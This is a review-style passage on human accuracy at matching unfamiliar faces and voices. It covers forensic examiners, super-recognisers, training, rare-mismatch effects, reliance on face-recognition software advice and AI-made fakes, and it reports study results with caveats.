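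The system scored 0.42 and the best listener 0.51, where lower is better. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or worse, so a court would have done at least as well with no information. Australians did best and Spanish speakers worst. Some listeners may have heard the voices well enough but chosen their numbers badly, and one of the paper's reviewers objected that nobody had trained them or calibrated their answers. Basu and colleagues reply that nobody does this for judges either. The size of the numbers cannot fully explain the gap, because the system also put 87% of the pairs on the correct side of 1, a higher share than any listener did.

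Another 57 North Americans saw the system's likelihood ratio for each pair while they listened. They did much better than those who had only listened, but the best of them scored 0.43, slightly worse than the system alone. Basu and colleagues conclude that judges should rely on a validated system and not add their own comparison.

That advice is reasonable for strangers' voices in recordings like these, but it does not cover a witness who knows the speaker well. One of the researchers, Geoffrey Morrison, also directs a forensic consultancy, an interest that the paper declares. People have sometimes done better than automatic systems. In the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) mention a study with high-quality clips under two seconds long, in which the calibrated average of many listeners scored 0.43 and an older kind of automatic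 system scored 0.74 (lower is better). That result may not apply to a judge, who is a single listener and is not calibrated.

More than 90% of the listeners in the courtroom experiment leaned more towards "different speakers" than the system did. The second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether poor recordings were the cause by warning one new group about the sound quality and giving others clean versions of the same speech. The leaning remained in every group, although clean sound improved the system's score from 0.40 to 0.10. In a trial, a judge who has heard the other evidence against a defendant may lean the opposite way, but there is no guarantee that the two biases would cancel out.

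### Comparing faces with voices

People often mistake photos or recordings of one unfamiliar person for several different people, but they do this less when they know the person. They also mistake two people for one when the faces or voices are sufficiently alike, as the Sydney passport officers and the *Mr Tickle* listeners did.

It is much harder to say whether unfamiliar faces or voices are easier to match. In *Familiarity Is Key*, Stevenage, Edey and colleagues (2024) gave 157 people the short Glasgow face test and a test with 40 pairs of unfamiliar voices. Participants averaged 86% on faces and 89% on voices. But the short Glasgow test uses unusually hard pairs. For the voice test, the researchers picked similar-sounding voices by ear, and each clip was one sentence in a standard southern British accent. If they had used the *Breaking Bad* clips, on which listeners who didn't know the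 voices scored 60% to 69%, faces would have looked much easier. People who did well on one test were only slightly more likely to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.14).

Comparing the number of piles is just as unsafe. Strangers made more piles from the *Breaking Bad* clips than from the photographs of the two Dutch celebrities, but nobody had checked that the photographs varied as much as the clips.

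There is better evidence that voices are harder than faces when people have to name somebody famous. Stevenage and colleagues cite a study in which people named 84% of celebrities from their faces and 66% from their voices. But naming also depends on memory, and we may see a celebrity's face far more often than we hear the voice. For strangers, the closest to a fair test is an experiment in which 46 people sorted both the faces and the voices of the same two Canadian actors. Even then, an actor's voice may vary more between clips than his face does between photographs.

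## Do experience, training or talent make up for the missing knowledge?

Experience, training and talent only partly make up for the missing knowledge. Years of practice at matching strangers' faces do little by themselves, and short training courses do no better. Testing people and choosing the best helps much more, as does the slow, structured method of forensic examiners, the trained professionals who compare faces for police or courts. But a checker still doesn't know how a particular stranger's face varies, and even the best groups make mistakes.

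### Years of service

The Sydney passport officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, and some for over twenty. In the test with live students, White and colleagues found no relationship between the officers' accuracy and their years of service.

Two further tests gave the same result. In the first, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs on a screen. The officers took much longer but were not reliably more accurate overall. They did better in only one of four conditions, when a new photograph and an official ID photograph showed the same person. In the second test, 30 officers took the short Glasgow test and averaged 79.2%, compared with a norm of 81.3%. They saw each pair for only six seconds, so the small shortfall means little.

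With about 30 officers in each test, White and colleagues could have missed a weak benefit of experience. A strong benefit should have produced clearly positive correlations with years of service, but the three correlations were −0.24, zero and −0.11. Officers' scores did vary widely, however, from below 70% to 100%.

White and colleagues think practice fails because officers get little feedback and may not realise the task is hard. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, since no group of officers received feedback. Practice probably also fails because studying one face helps little with the next.

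### Training courses

Nearly all the Sydney officers had also taken a short course, which taught them to "break the face into parts and compare each segment". *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses of this kind, most of them from police forces, passport offices and border agencies. All eleven covered facial anatomy and instructed trainees to compare faces feature by feature. Most also explained how lighting, lenses and distance from the camera change how a face looks in a photograph. Fewer than half mentioned that matching strangers is difficult.

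These courses do teach some of the ways faces vary, such as earlobes drooping with age. But this knowledge is about faces in general, so a trainee still has to guess how much a particular face has changed.

Towler and colleagues then tested four of the courses by giving people matching tests before and after. Two one-hour online courses did not improve the accuracy of 60 students. A half-day course did not improve the accuracy of 204 employees of an Australian government agency, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. Yet 93% of these employees believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of a control group who took a course on resolving conflicts. An agency that judges its training by asking the trainees would therefore conclude that it works.

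The fourth course lasted three days and introduced 32 British police staff to the methods of forensic examiners. Their scores rose to 93% on the Glasgow test and also improved on a test with photographs of male models. Their scores did not improve on pairs that resembled their real cases, such as a police mugshot and a poor security-camera image. After the course they got 72% of these pairs right, while students who had taken only ineffective training got 71%. Poor images may lack the detail that a feature-by-feature comparison needs.

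All eleven courses included exercises with feedback, so a little feedback is evidently not enough. White and colleagues describe training built around feedback as promising, with modest gains. Towler and colleagues point to an experiment in which weak performers worked with strong ones and did better on later tests, which suggests a good mentor may help.

Another approach is to tell people which facial features to compare. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In one, people who concentrated on the most informative features became more accurate overall but also accepted more mismatched faces as matches. In the other, people improved while researchers directed them to useful features but could not pick out those features on their own afterwards.

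### How forensic examiners compare faces

A passport officer has to decide quickly, while a forensic examiner may spend many hours on one case. Examiners compare the two faces one feature at a time, looking for similarities and differences. They can then explain their reasons to a court, which would be hard if they relied on an overall impression.

White, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, tested 27 examiners at a professional meeting held at the FBI academy in Virginia. They compared them with 32 students and with 14 other people at the meeting, such as managers and technical staff, who did not compare faces as part of their daily work. Everyone took three tests:

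- the Glasgow test;
- a test with pairs that leading algorithms had always got wrong, in which the photographs also showed the body;
- a test with difficult pairs that appeared for either two or 30 seconds, and either upright or upside down.

The examiners had the highest average in every condition, followed by their colleagues and then the students. Their lead over the students was always statistically reliable. Their lead over their colleagues was reliable on the Glasgow test, and on the third test when they had 30 seconds, but not when they had only two seconds. A longer look helped everyone, the examiners most. The colleagues also scored above the norm on the Glasgow test, so some of the examiners' advantage may come from being interested in the task or knowing how hard it is.

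Turning the faces upside down harmed the examiners' accuracy less than the students'. Inversion mainly disrupts our quick impression of a whole face, so this suggests examiners rely more on details. The Royal Society's *Face identification by forensic experts* (2015) explains that the quick impression misses some useful information that training lets examiners use, although the researchers do not know exactly what it is.

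If they are right, examiners partly make up for not knowing the person by getting more information from the comparison sample, which requires a good sample. David White, who led the research, points out in UNSW's *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015) that the photographs came from high-resolution cameras in good light, with everyone looking straight ahead. Surveillance images are often much worse.

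Examiners seem to be especially good at noticing that two faces differ. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), they made fewer false identifications than other groups but missed just as many true matches. Ritchie and Burton's students showed the opposite pattern, improving only at accepting true matches. Careful comparison and familiarity may therefore reduce different kinds of error.

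Examiners also have an advantage when part of the face is hidden. Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, used 20 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph of someone in a face mask. The researchers chose pairs so difficult that volunteers in a pilot study got 51% right.

| Group | Right | Wrong | No decision |
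|---|---|---|---|
| 84 members of the public | 57.5% | 39.1% | 3.4% |
| 61 examiners | 74.8% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| 39 professional teams | 79.6% | 9.2% | 11.2% |

The examiners and teams had eight weeks and their usual tools, while the public did the test in one sitting, so method and training may not explain the whole difference in results. Even with the extra time and tools, examiners working alone were wrong about one pair in six.

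Hahn and colleagues studied which features specialists choose to look at. They showed 27 specialists two faces and a third that was completely covered. The specialists had to decide which of the two people the hidden face belonged to, uncovering one feature at a time and losing points for each feature after the first. When they could choose the features, they made 76% of their decisions after seeing only one, usually the ears. Across the experiment, specialists who had seen only the ears were right 93% of the time. They rarely chose the forehead, but were about as accurate on the few occasions when it was the only feature showing.

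This result doesn't show that an ear is enough to identify a stranger, because the specialists knew that one of the two faces had to be right. Such information makes the decision easier, as it did for the Aberdeen students who knew that their cards showed two women. No untrained people did the task, so we cannot tell how much of the specialists' success was due to expertise.

### Are examiners trained or talented?

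The three-day course did not make police staff perform like examiners. Their ratings of individual features became no better at separating matches from mismatches, and inverting the faces hindered them as much as before. Examiners train for much longer, with mentoring and feedback on their decisions from senior colleagues. This may explain the difference, but the job may also attract people who are already good with faces.

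*Jack of all trades, master of one* (2024) offers some evidence that both talent and training or experience help. It reports on 85 forensic examiners who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms. Each group did best in its own field, as we would expect if specialised training or experience matters. But examiners also beat novices outside their field, perhaps because they were more talented or careful to begin with, or because careful comparison is partly a general skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test people before they train and follow them for years.

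### Choosing people by test

Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise or match faces. Researchers identify them with tests, but there is no agreed pass mark. Bate, Portch and Mestry warn in *When two fields collide* (2021) that researchers define and identify super-recognisers inconsistently, so a result from one group may not hold for another.

London's Metropolitan Police set up a team of super-recognisers from its own ranks. Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016) tested four of them in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*. The four averaged 95.8% on the short Glasgow test, compared with the norm of 81.3%. On a harder test with photographs of male models, they averaged 90.3%, compared with 73.6% for students. These differences are large, but the sample is very small, and the police do not publish how they choose the team.

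We know much more about how a police force in Australia chose its super-recognisers. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, describe how 1,600 employees of the New South Wales Police Force took three online tests of matching and remembering faces. The researchers tried two rules for selecting the best:

- The strict rule required a score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the norm on every test, which is roughly the top 5% each time. Only 15 people passed.
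- The looser rule required the average of the three scores to be that high. It admitted 54 people, including the 15.

Thirty-eight of the 54 came back for more tests many weeks later, including 11 who had passed the strict rule. Retesting matters because a very high score may be partly luck. In one new test, participants had to decide whether a face appeared in a list of similar faces that facial recognition software had produced. The 38 averaged 65.4%, and the 11 among them averaged 73.4%. Both groups did much better than students and about as well as forensic examiners. But nobody got everything right on this test or on another that compared selfies with passport photographs.

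Selection has other limits. The super-recognisers were better than students at recognising a face they had seen before, but no better at remembering the scene where they had seen it. A police force that wants a witness to place a suspect at a particular location would need more than a good score on a face test. All of these tests also used photographs of real people, so the results may not apply to AI-made faces.

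Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared seven super-recognisers with students and examiners from earlier studies. On difficult pairs that also showed the body, the super-recognisers scored 97%, the students 82% and the examiners 90%. On the test with lists of similar faces, the super-recognisers scored 76%, the students 46% and the examiners 69%. The super-recognisers were clearly better than the students. Their lead over the examiners could have been chance, because the second comparison involved only seven super-recognisers and eight examiners. Such small numbers also can't prove that the two groups are equally good.

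Super-recognisers and examiners differ more clearly when they have little time. Dunn and colleagues gave their super-recognisers the same two-second and 30-second tests that the examiners had taken in Virginia. The super-recognisers did much better than the examiners at two seconds, but there was no reliable difference at 30. Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers identify strangers with the quick, automatic processes that the rest of us use for people we know, while examiners bypass those processes.

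Super-recognisers may be able to switch to comparing details when they have enough time. When participants had two seconds to look, turning the faces upside down reduced the super-recognisers' accuracy as much as the students'. When they had 30 seconds, it reduced the super-recognisers' accuracy less than the students' and about as much as the examiners'.

### The same pairs for everyone

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave the same 20 difficult pairs of face photographs to 57 forensic face examiners, 13 super-recognisers, 30 facial reviewers (professionals trained to make faster and less thorough comparisons), 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Everyone rated each pair from −3 (strong support that the photographs showed different people) to +3 (strong support that they showed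 the same person). The students did the test in one session, and everyone else had three months.

The table shows their results alongside those from a professional test that European forensic institutes run each year. Towler and colleagues also gave that test to super-recognisers, algorithms and untrained people. Both tests have 20 pairs, but the pairs are different. The figures are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

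| Group | Phillips and colleagues (median) | Towler and colleagues, professional test (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, deciding as groups | not tested | 0.97 |
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 | not tested |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | not tested |
| Students or other untrained people | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Algorithms | 0.68 to 0.96 (four scores) | 0.88 |

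The differences between face examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers were too small to be reliable. The fingerprint examiners had the same three months and are used to careful forensic work, but they do not specialise in faces. They beat the students but fell well short of the face examiners, so extra time and care cannot explain all of the face examiners' advantage.

Scores varied widely within every group. Each group of face specialists included at least one person who did worse than the typical student and at least one with a perfect score. Some fingerprint examiner also got a perfect score. Just over half of the face examiners scored above the 95th percentile for students. A job title is therefore weak evidence that a particular person is good at matching faces, and an employer would learn more by testing them.

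The algorithms in this experiment are now badly out of date. The oldest, from 2015, did about as well as the students, and the best, from 2017, scored higher than 73% of the face specialists. Towler and colleagues tested ten free, publicly available networks, which did about as well as human experts. More recently, Noyes and colleagues found that six algorithms were highly accurate on the masked faces that members of the public often got wrong. So software can now match strangers well even when a mask covers half the face, but we can't tell from results on 20 pairs how often it would fail at a busy border.

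### How sure they are when they are wrong

A court will probably give more weight to a witness who sounds certain. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, therefore reanalysed the ratings that Phillips and colleagues collected. Examiners used the whole scale and most often chose +2 or −2. Super-recognisers preferred +3 and −3 and tended to avoid zero. Pairs of examiners also agreed more than pairs of super-recognisers, averaging 0.48 and 0.26 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. In both groups, people who were more confident on average also tended to be more accurate.

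Towler and colleagues found a bigger difference on the professional test. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, an error that could lead to an innocent person being convicted. The examiners made no such errors. They answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers. The examiners' criterion was close to neutral (−0.10), while the super-recognisers leaned strongly towards "same" (−1.08).

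However, the 16 examiners each saw only seven pairs of different people, making 112 decisions in all. Finding no errors in 112 decisions is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 3%. The larger group of examiners in the 2018 experiment made this error on 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. The super-recognisers in that experiment made it about as often, but they more often made the opposite confident error, deciding that two photographs of the same person showed different people. Super-recognisers' tendency to answer "same" may therefore depend on the photographs or on which super-recognisers take part.

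Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognisers for tasks where speed matters and somebody can quickly check a false match, such as searching for a face in a crowd, and examiners for court evidence. That seems sensible, mainly because examiners more often say when they cannot tell.

### Averaging separate judgements

Phillips and colleagues also had a computer average the ratings of several people who had judged the same pairs separately. The median score rose to a perfect 1 with four examiners or three super-recognisers. Averaging ordinary people's ratings also helps, but ten students together reached only 0.88, below the score of one typical examiner.

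A score of 1 means that every pair showing one person received a higher average rating than every pair showing two different people. A court could not use that score to decide how high a rating has to be before it should accept a match. The test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score does not mean that such a group would never make a mistake.

One examiner combined with the best algorithm also reached a median accuracy of 1, better than two examiners together. Adding the 2015 algorithm did not improve a single examiner's accuracy. In the later comparison by Towler and colleagues, combinations of human experts and algorithms scored between 0.92 and 0.99.

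Combining people with algorithms works well because they tend to make different mistakes, and averaging their ratings can cancel only the errors they don't share. When two photographs showed different people, pairs that humans rated as more alike tended to get slightly lower similarity scores from the algorithms (an average correlation of −0.19). Averaging in an algorithm's score could therefore lower the rating of a lookalike who had fooled the examiner. This depends on the examiner rating the pair without first seeing the algorithm's answer, as the examiners in both studies did.

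## How do confidence, rare errors and machine advice affect a checker?

A checker's results depend on more than skill with faces. Checkers miss more impostors when impostors are rare, and advice from software changes their answers whether or not the advice is right. People also tend to trust the check more than they should.

### Why people trust photo-ID

Banks, shops and border agencies keep asking for photo-ID even though people are bad at matching strangers' faces. Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2015) call this a paradox in *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity*. They suggest that we think all face recognition is easy because we easily recognise the people we know.

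To test this, they showed 32 pairs of photographs to 30 people in Britain and 30 in Australia. Half of the pairs were of minor British celebrities and half were of minor Australian ones, so each face was familiar in one country and unknown in the other. After judging a pair, participants predicted how many people out of 100 would get it right.

British and Australian viewers each did much better with their own country's celebrities. British viewers had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.15 with British faces and 1.35 with Australian faces. Australian viewers had a sensitivity of 2.32 with Australian faces and 1.15 with British ones. Both groups saw the same pairs, so the difference came from knowing the faces.

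The predictions were less clear. Half of the participants predicted how well "passport controllers" would do, and expected them to do better on the faces that the participants themselves knew. The other half predicted how well "students in Germany" would do, and expected them to do about equally well on both sets. The first group may have imagined passport controllers from their own country, who would know the same celebrities, which would make their predictions reasonable.

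Ritchie and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment, in which they asked 20 British people about either "passport controllers in Germany" or "students in Germany". Both groups now predicted better results for the British celebrities, whom few Germans would know, so the bias appeared even when the imagined viewers were foreign. The researchers could not explain why the predictions about German students had changed between the experiments. The change may be due to chance, because only about ten people in the second experiment made predictions about each group.

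Two more experiments gave mostly similar results. Older and younger adults each expected the general public to do better with celebrities from their own generation. People at the University of Aberdeen expected others to do better with Aberdeen staff than with Glasgow staff. People at Glasgow tended to expect the opposite, though the difference was not quite reliable.

Ritchie and colleagues think people judge how hard a comparison is for everyone by how easy they find it themselves. Similarly, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. But the face-matching experiments only compared predictions for two sets of faces, and none tested the officials who decide when to require photo-ID. Those officials may also keep photo-ID because it is cheap and they have nothing better.

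### How much people know about their own accuracy

People have some idea of which of their decisions to trust. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge 78 difficult pairs of faces, each shown for at most ten seconds. People were right 57% of the time when they said they were guessing, 63% when they answered "probably" and 74% when they answered "definitely". An employer could therefore use low confidence to choose cases for a second check, but should not skip the check whenever somebody is sure, because about a quarter of the "definitely" answers were wrong.

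People know less about how good they are overall. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 56 Londoners to estimate their score on a test they had just finished. The estimates correlated at 0.34 with the real scores, so they accounted for only about 12% of the variation in scores between people. Asking staff how good they are is thus a poor substitute for testing them.

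### Missing what is rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists know it best from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when the researchers changed only how often targets appeared.

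Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, looked for the same effect in face matching. They used photographs taken an average of a year and a half apart, and either 50% or 10% of the pairs were mismatches. According to Mueller and colleagues, people missed 25% of the mismatches when mismatches were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a figure closer to 20% for common mismatches.

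The effect remained when Papesh and Goldinger let people correct their answers, made them confirm how certain they were, or gave them a second look at the faces. Haste therefore seems unlikely to explain it, even though a person who expects a match may stop looking too soon.

A change of criterion explains the effect better. Someone who expects few impostors needs stronger evidence before deciding that two faces differ. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is the right thing to do. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the fewest mistakes in total is:

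c = ln(mismatches ÷ matches) / d′

Suppose a checker with a d′ of 2 sees 100 travellers, ten of them impostors. With a neutral criterion, the checker rejects about 14 genuine travellers and accepts 2 impostors, making 16 mistakes. The formula gives a criterion of −1.1, a strong leaning towards "same". With that criterion, the checker makes only seven mistakes, but five of them are accepted impostors, half of all the impostors. This result is worse than the first, despite fewer mistakes, if letting in an impostor is much worse than delaying a genuine traveller.

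### Feedback can make it worse

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested feedback as a remedy. They told some students after every decision whether it was right, told others only when they were wrong, and gave a third group no feedback. Mismatches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs.

With photographs taken at least six months apart, the students who received feedback shifted towards whichever answer was usually correct, but those who received none did not reliably shift. With selfies taken at least a year before the other photograph, all three groups shifted their criterion, and rare mismatches also reduced sensitivity among students who had feedback on every decision. Each combination of feedback and mismatch rate had only about nine students, so the finer differences between groups are uncertain.

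Feedback can improve matching, but people also learn from it how rare mismatches are. Feedback at a real border could be especially unhelpful, because it would mostly concern honest travellers.

A lack of feedback may also explain why some experiments found no low-prevalence effect. In a 2010 experiment without feedback, participants saw 49 pairs that included either 24 mismatches or none, followed by one last mismatch. Those who had seen none were no more likely to miss it. Weatherford and colleagues also point out that the two people in the last mismatch looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches. The group that had seen many obvious mismatches may have been less ready for a subtle one.

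Evidence from other tasks also suggests that people start missing more targets only after they learn that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people got feedback. In some simpler sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as belonging to the rare category. Border officers know from the job that impostors are rare, even without feedback, so these experiments do not settle how large the effect is for them.

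### Tests with security staff

Professional experience did not protect ID checkers from this effect in *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021). The study recruited 24 people who had checked ID cards professionally for at least a year and 54 who had not, and asked them to compare photographs with pictures of American state ID cards. Both groups missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, and wrongly rejected more matches when matches were rare. The professionals also did no better in two further experiments, which replaced the still photograph with a video and the ID card with a passport.

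These tests resemble the job more closely than most, though participants took them online and faced no consequences for mistakes. The first experiment included so few professionals that it could have missed a modest advantage on their part, but a large one is unlikely.

In other kinds of search, researchers have had some success with inserting a short run of trials with many targets and giving feedback only during that run, so that people come to expect targets. They have also had some success with exaggerating feedback about misses, but in one breast-screening experiment this made people too ready to report a target. In face matching, however, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson note that short runs with many mismatches did not remove the bias, and neither did warnings or extra time.

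The effect of rare mismatches is less certain when people also receive advice from software. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people such advice and set the share of mismatches at 50%, 10% or 5%. People leaned more towards "match" when mismatches were rare, but their accuracy did not reliably change. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the 10% and 5% conditions contained only four and two mismatches, and the faces differed between conditions.

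### One impostor in a thousand

Rarity causes trouble even for a checker whose error rates stay the same. Suppose an officer with the error rates that White and colleagues measured in Sydney (14% of false photographs accepted, 6% of valid ones rejected) checks 1,000 travellers, one of whom is an impostor. On average, the officer catches 0.86 impostors and flags 60 honest people. The share of flags that are right is:

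(0.001 × 0.86) / (0.001 × 0.86 + 0.999 × 0.06) ≈ 1.4%

So the officer would stop about 70 honest travellers for every impostor. Kokje and colleagues report that Heathrow Airport handled over 235,000 international passengers a day in July 2023. If officers with these error rates had checked them all, they would have flagged about 14,000 honest people a day.

No airport could work like that, so officers would have to accept doubtful matches more often. The calculation holds the error rates fixed, but the low-prevalence effect makes misses more common. The table shows what happens if the officer's sensitivity stays the same and only the criterion moves. The last two rows assume that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread.

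| Honest travellers flagged | Impostors missed | Honest people flagged per 1,000 checks | Impostors caught per 1,000 checks | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14% | 60 | 0.86 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 38% | 10 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 0.4% | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 11% |

Even the officer in the last row, who misses half the impostors, is wrong about nearly nine in ten flags. A second, more careful check can clear the honest people who were flagged, but it can't catch the impostors who weren't. More sensitive software could reduce both problems, which is one reason for border agencies to use it.

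### Choosing from a machine's list

Face-matching software can compare two photographs, but police and passport agencies also use it to search a database for the faces most like a given one. A person then decides whether any of them is a match. This is hard because the software has filled the list with lookalikes.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested how well people check the list of possible matches that such software returns. Identity Week reports that students and passport officers were wrong half the time when deciding whether a person was on the list, even though the officers used the software in their daily work. Specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points, but were still wrong about three times in ten.

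The layout of the list may matter too. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) studied a task based on the system Italian police use. That system searches more than ten million images and always returns 50 candidates, even when the right person is not in the database. Each candidate appears with a percentage showing how similar the software rates it.

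In the experiment, 180 untrained participants looked at a face for five seconds, then searched for that person in a list of 50 faces. They could click on any candidate to see the two faces side by side. Half the lists did not contain the person.

| Layout | Correct overall | Wrong person chosen when the right one was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of several faces | 67% | 28% |
| Column of four faces | 56% | 41% |
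| One face at a time | 57% | 40% |

The grid did best, perhaps because seeing many similar faces together makes each one look less special. But participants began from memory, some of the faces were AI-made, and nobody had trained for the task. Police should therefore test the layouts with their own staff before changing anything.

Overall, the percentages did not reliably change accuracy. Police are sometimes told to ignore them, so the researchers gave one group the same instruction. Among people who saw one face at a time, those told to ignore the percentages made about 47 side-by-side comparisons, compared with 27 for those who saw no percentages. The extra comparisons did not make them more accurate. Across the whole experiment, people who compared more tended to do slightly worse, possibly because unsure people compare more.

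### Advice about a single pair

Software that compares just two faces usually answers "same" or "different", and people tend to shift their own judgements towards that answer. Hua and colleagues describe an early experiment with a fictitious algorithm that was right about 60% of pairs, wrong about 20% and undecided about the rest. Participants followed its labels to some extent even when told to ignore them. Kokje and colleagues report that after a round of entirely correct advice, with feedback, participants relied on the algorithm more and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

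Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. But following a machine is often sensible, since good software now beats most people. Deferring to it can correct a checker's wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one, so researchers need to count both outcomes.

Hua and colleagues' experiment makes that possible. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change theirs without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong about six of the 78 pairs, two for each viewing time. The second column of the table follows from the averages the researchers report.

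| Time to look | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

People under more time pressure changed their answers more often and gained more from the advice. They did not become reliably worse at resisting wrong advice, but the advice was wrong only twice for each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

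In total, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times after seeing the system's answer, and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times. They also kept at least 1,300 wrong answers after seeing the right one. Participants averaged 78.9% with the system's help, but would have scored 92.3% if they had always copied it.

People's confidence was part of the problem. The published counts imply that when people had answered "definitely" and the system disagreed, the system was right at least 80% of the time. Yet people gave up fewer than a third of the wrong answers they had been sure of.

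Organisations often use a person to catch the machine's mistakes, but the advice made people less accurate on the pairs the machine got wrong. These results therefore don't justify always deferring to the machine. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that participants gave up about half of their wrong answers when the advice was right, and about 40% of their right answers when it was wrong. They had only a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

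Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, so disagreeing with it was always an error. They told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%, yet no participant reached 100% accuracy. Participants who were better at the task without help also made better use of the advice, with a correlation of 0.37. Their general trust in AI had no clear relation to how well they used the advice.

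### Whether more information helps

Telling people how accurate a system is may not change how much its advice helps them. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues gave 94 students advice from a real algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. They described its accuracy as 95% in one block of pairs, 70% in another and unknown in a third. The students did reliably better than without advice when they were told the accuracy was 95% or unknown. With the 70% label, the improvement was not quite reliable, but results under the three descriptions did not differ reliably from one another.

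The students did about 19% better on pairs where the advice was right than on those where it was wrong. Some of this gap may exist because pairs that an algorithm gets wrong are also hard for people. Hua and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing people's answers to the same pair before and after the advice, and they also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy.

Another idea is to show users the algorithm's similarity score for the two faces. A score close to the cut-off could warn them that the answer is doubtful. Mueller and colleagues showed such scores to one group and gave another group only "match" or "mismatch". Mismatches made up 10% of the pairs. The two groups had almost the same sensitivity, but people who saw only the verdict leaned more towards "match". Those people also changed their confidence as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, while people who saw the scores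 changed theirs less when the score was near the cut-off.

In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 people saw the verdict for every pair and the score for half of the pairs. Adding the score raised accuracy by about 1%. All of the benefit came when the advice was right, and people became more certain of their decisions. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 29% lower, and adding the score did not reduce this loss.

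One experiment showed people a score instead of a verdict, and the other showed both. A score alone may encourage people to weigh the evidence, while a score next to a verdict may just make the verdict look better supported. This is plausible, but neither study compared the two displays directly. Mueller and colleagues' system also made no errors, so their result cannot show that a score alone helps people catch errors.

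### Which cases to give to a person

An organisation could instead let software decide the clear cases and give people only the doubtful ones. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, the algorithm's mistakes were mostly near its cut-off, so a person would see many of them without checking every pair. Machine errors would also be less rare among the cases that person sees, which may help to limit the low-prevalence effect.

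But borderline pairs tend to be hard for people too. An average checker could replace the machine's mistakes with human ones, so these pairs should go to forensic examiners or to people who have done well on tests. These checkers should judge the faces before they see the machine's answer. Hua and colleagues' participants did this and still abandoned many correct answers after seeing the machine's, so it is safer to record the first judgement and combine it with the machine's score by a fixed rule, as Phillips and colleagues did.

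Such a rule needs good information about how often the software and the person are right on cases like these. Researchers can measure this in the laboratory, but an operator at a border, like someone taking advice from a chatbot, may have only a general accuracy figure from tests on easier cases.

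## What happens when the face or voice is an AI-made fake?

In nearly all the tests so far, each photograph or recording came from a real person, and the checker had to decide who it was. Now that software can make faces and voices, the checker may also have to decide whether the face or voice belongs to a real person. People are bad at this. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, where guessing would usually give 50%. They did best with audio, at 62%. The fakes varied widely in age and quality, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular fake.

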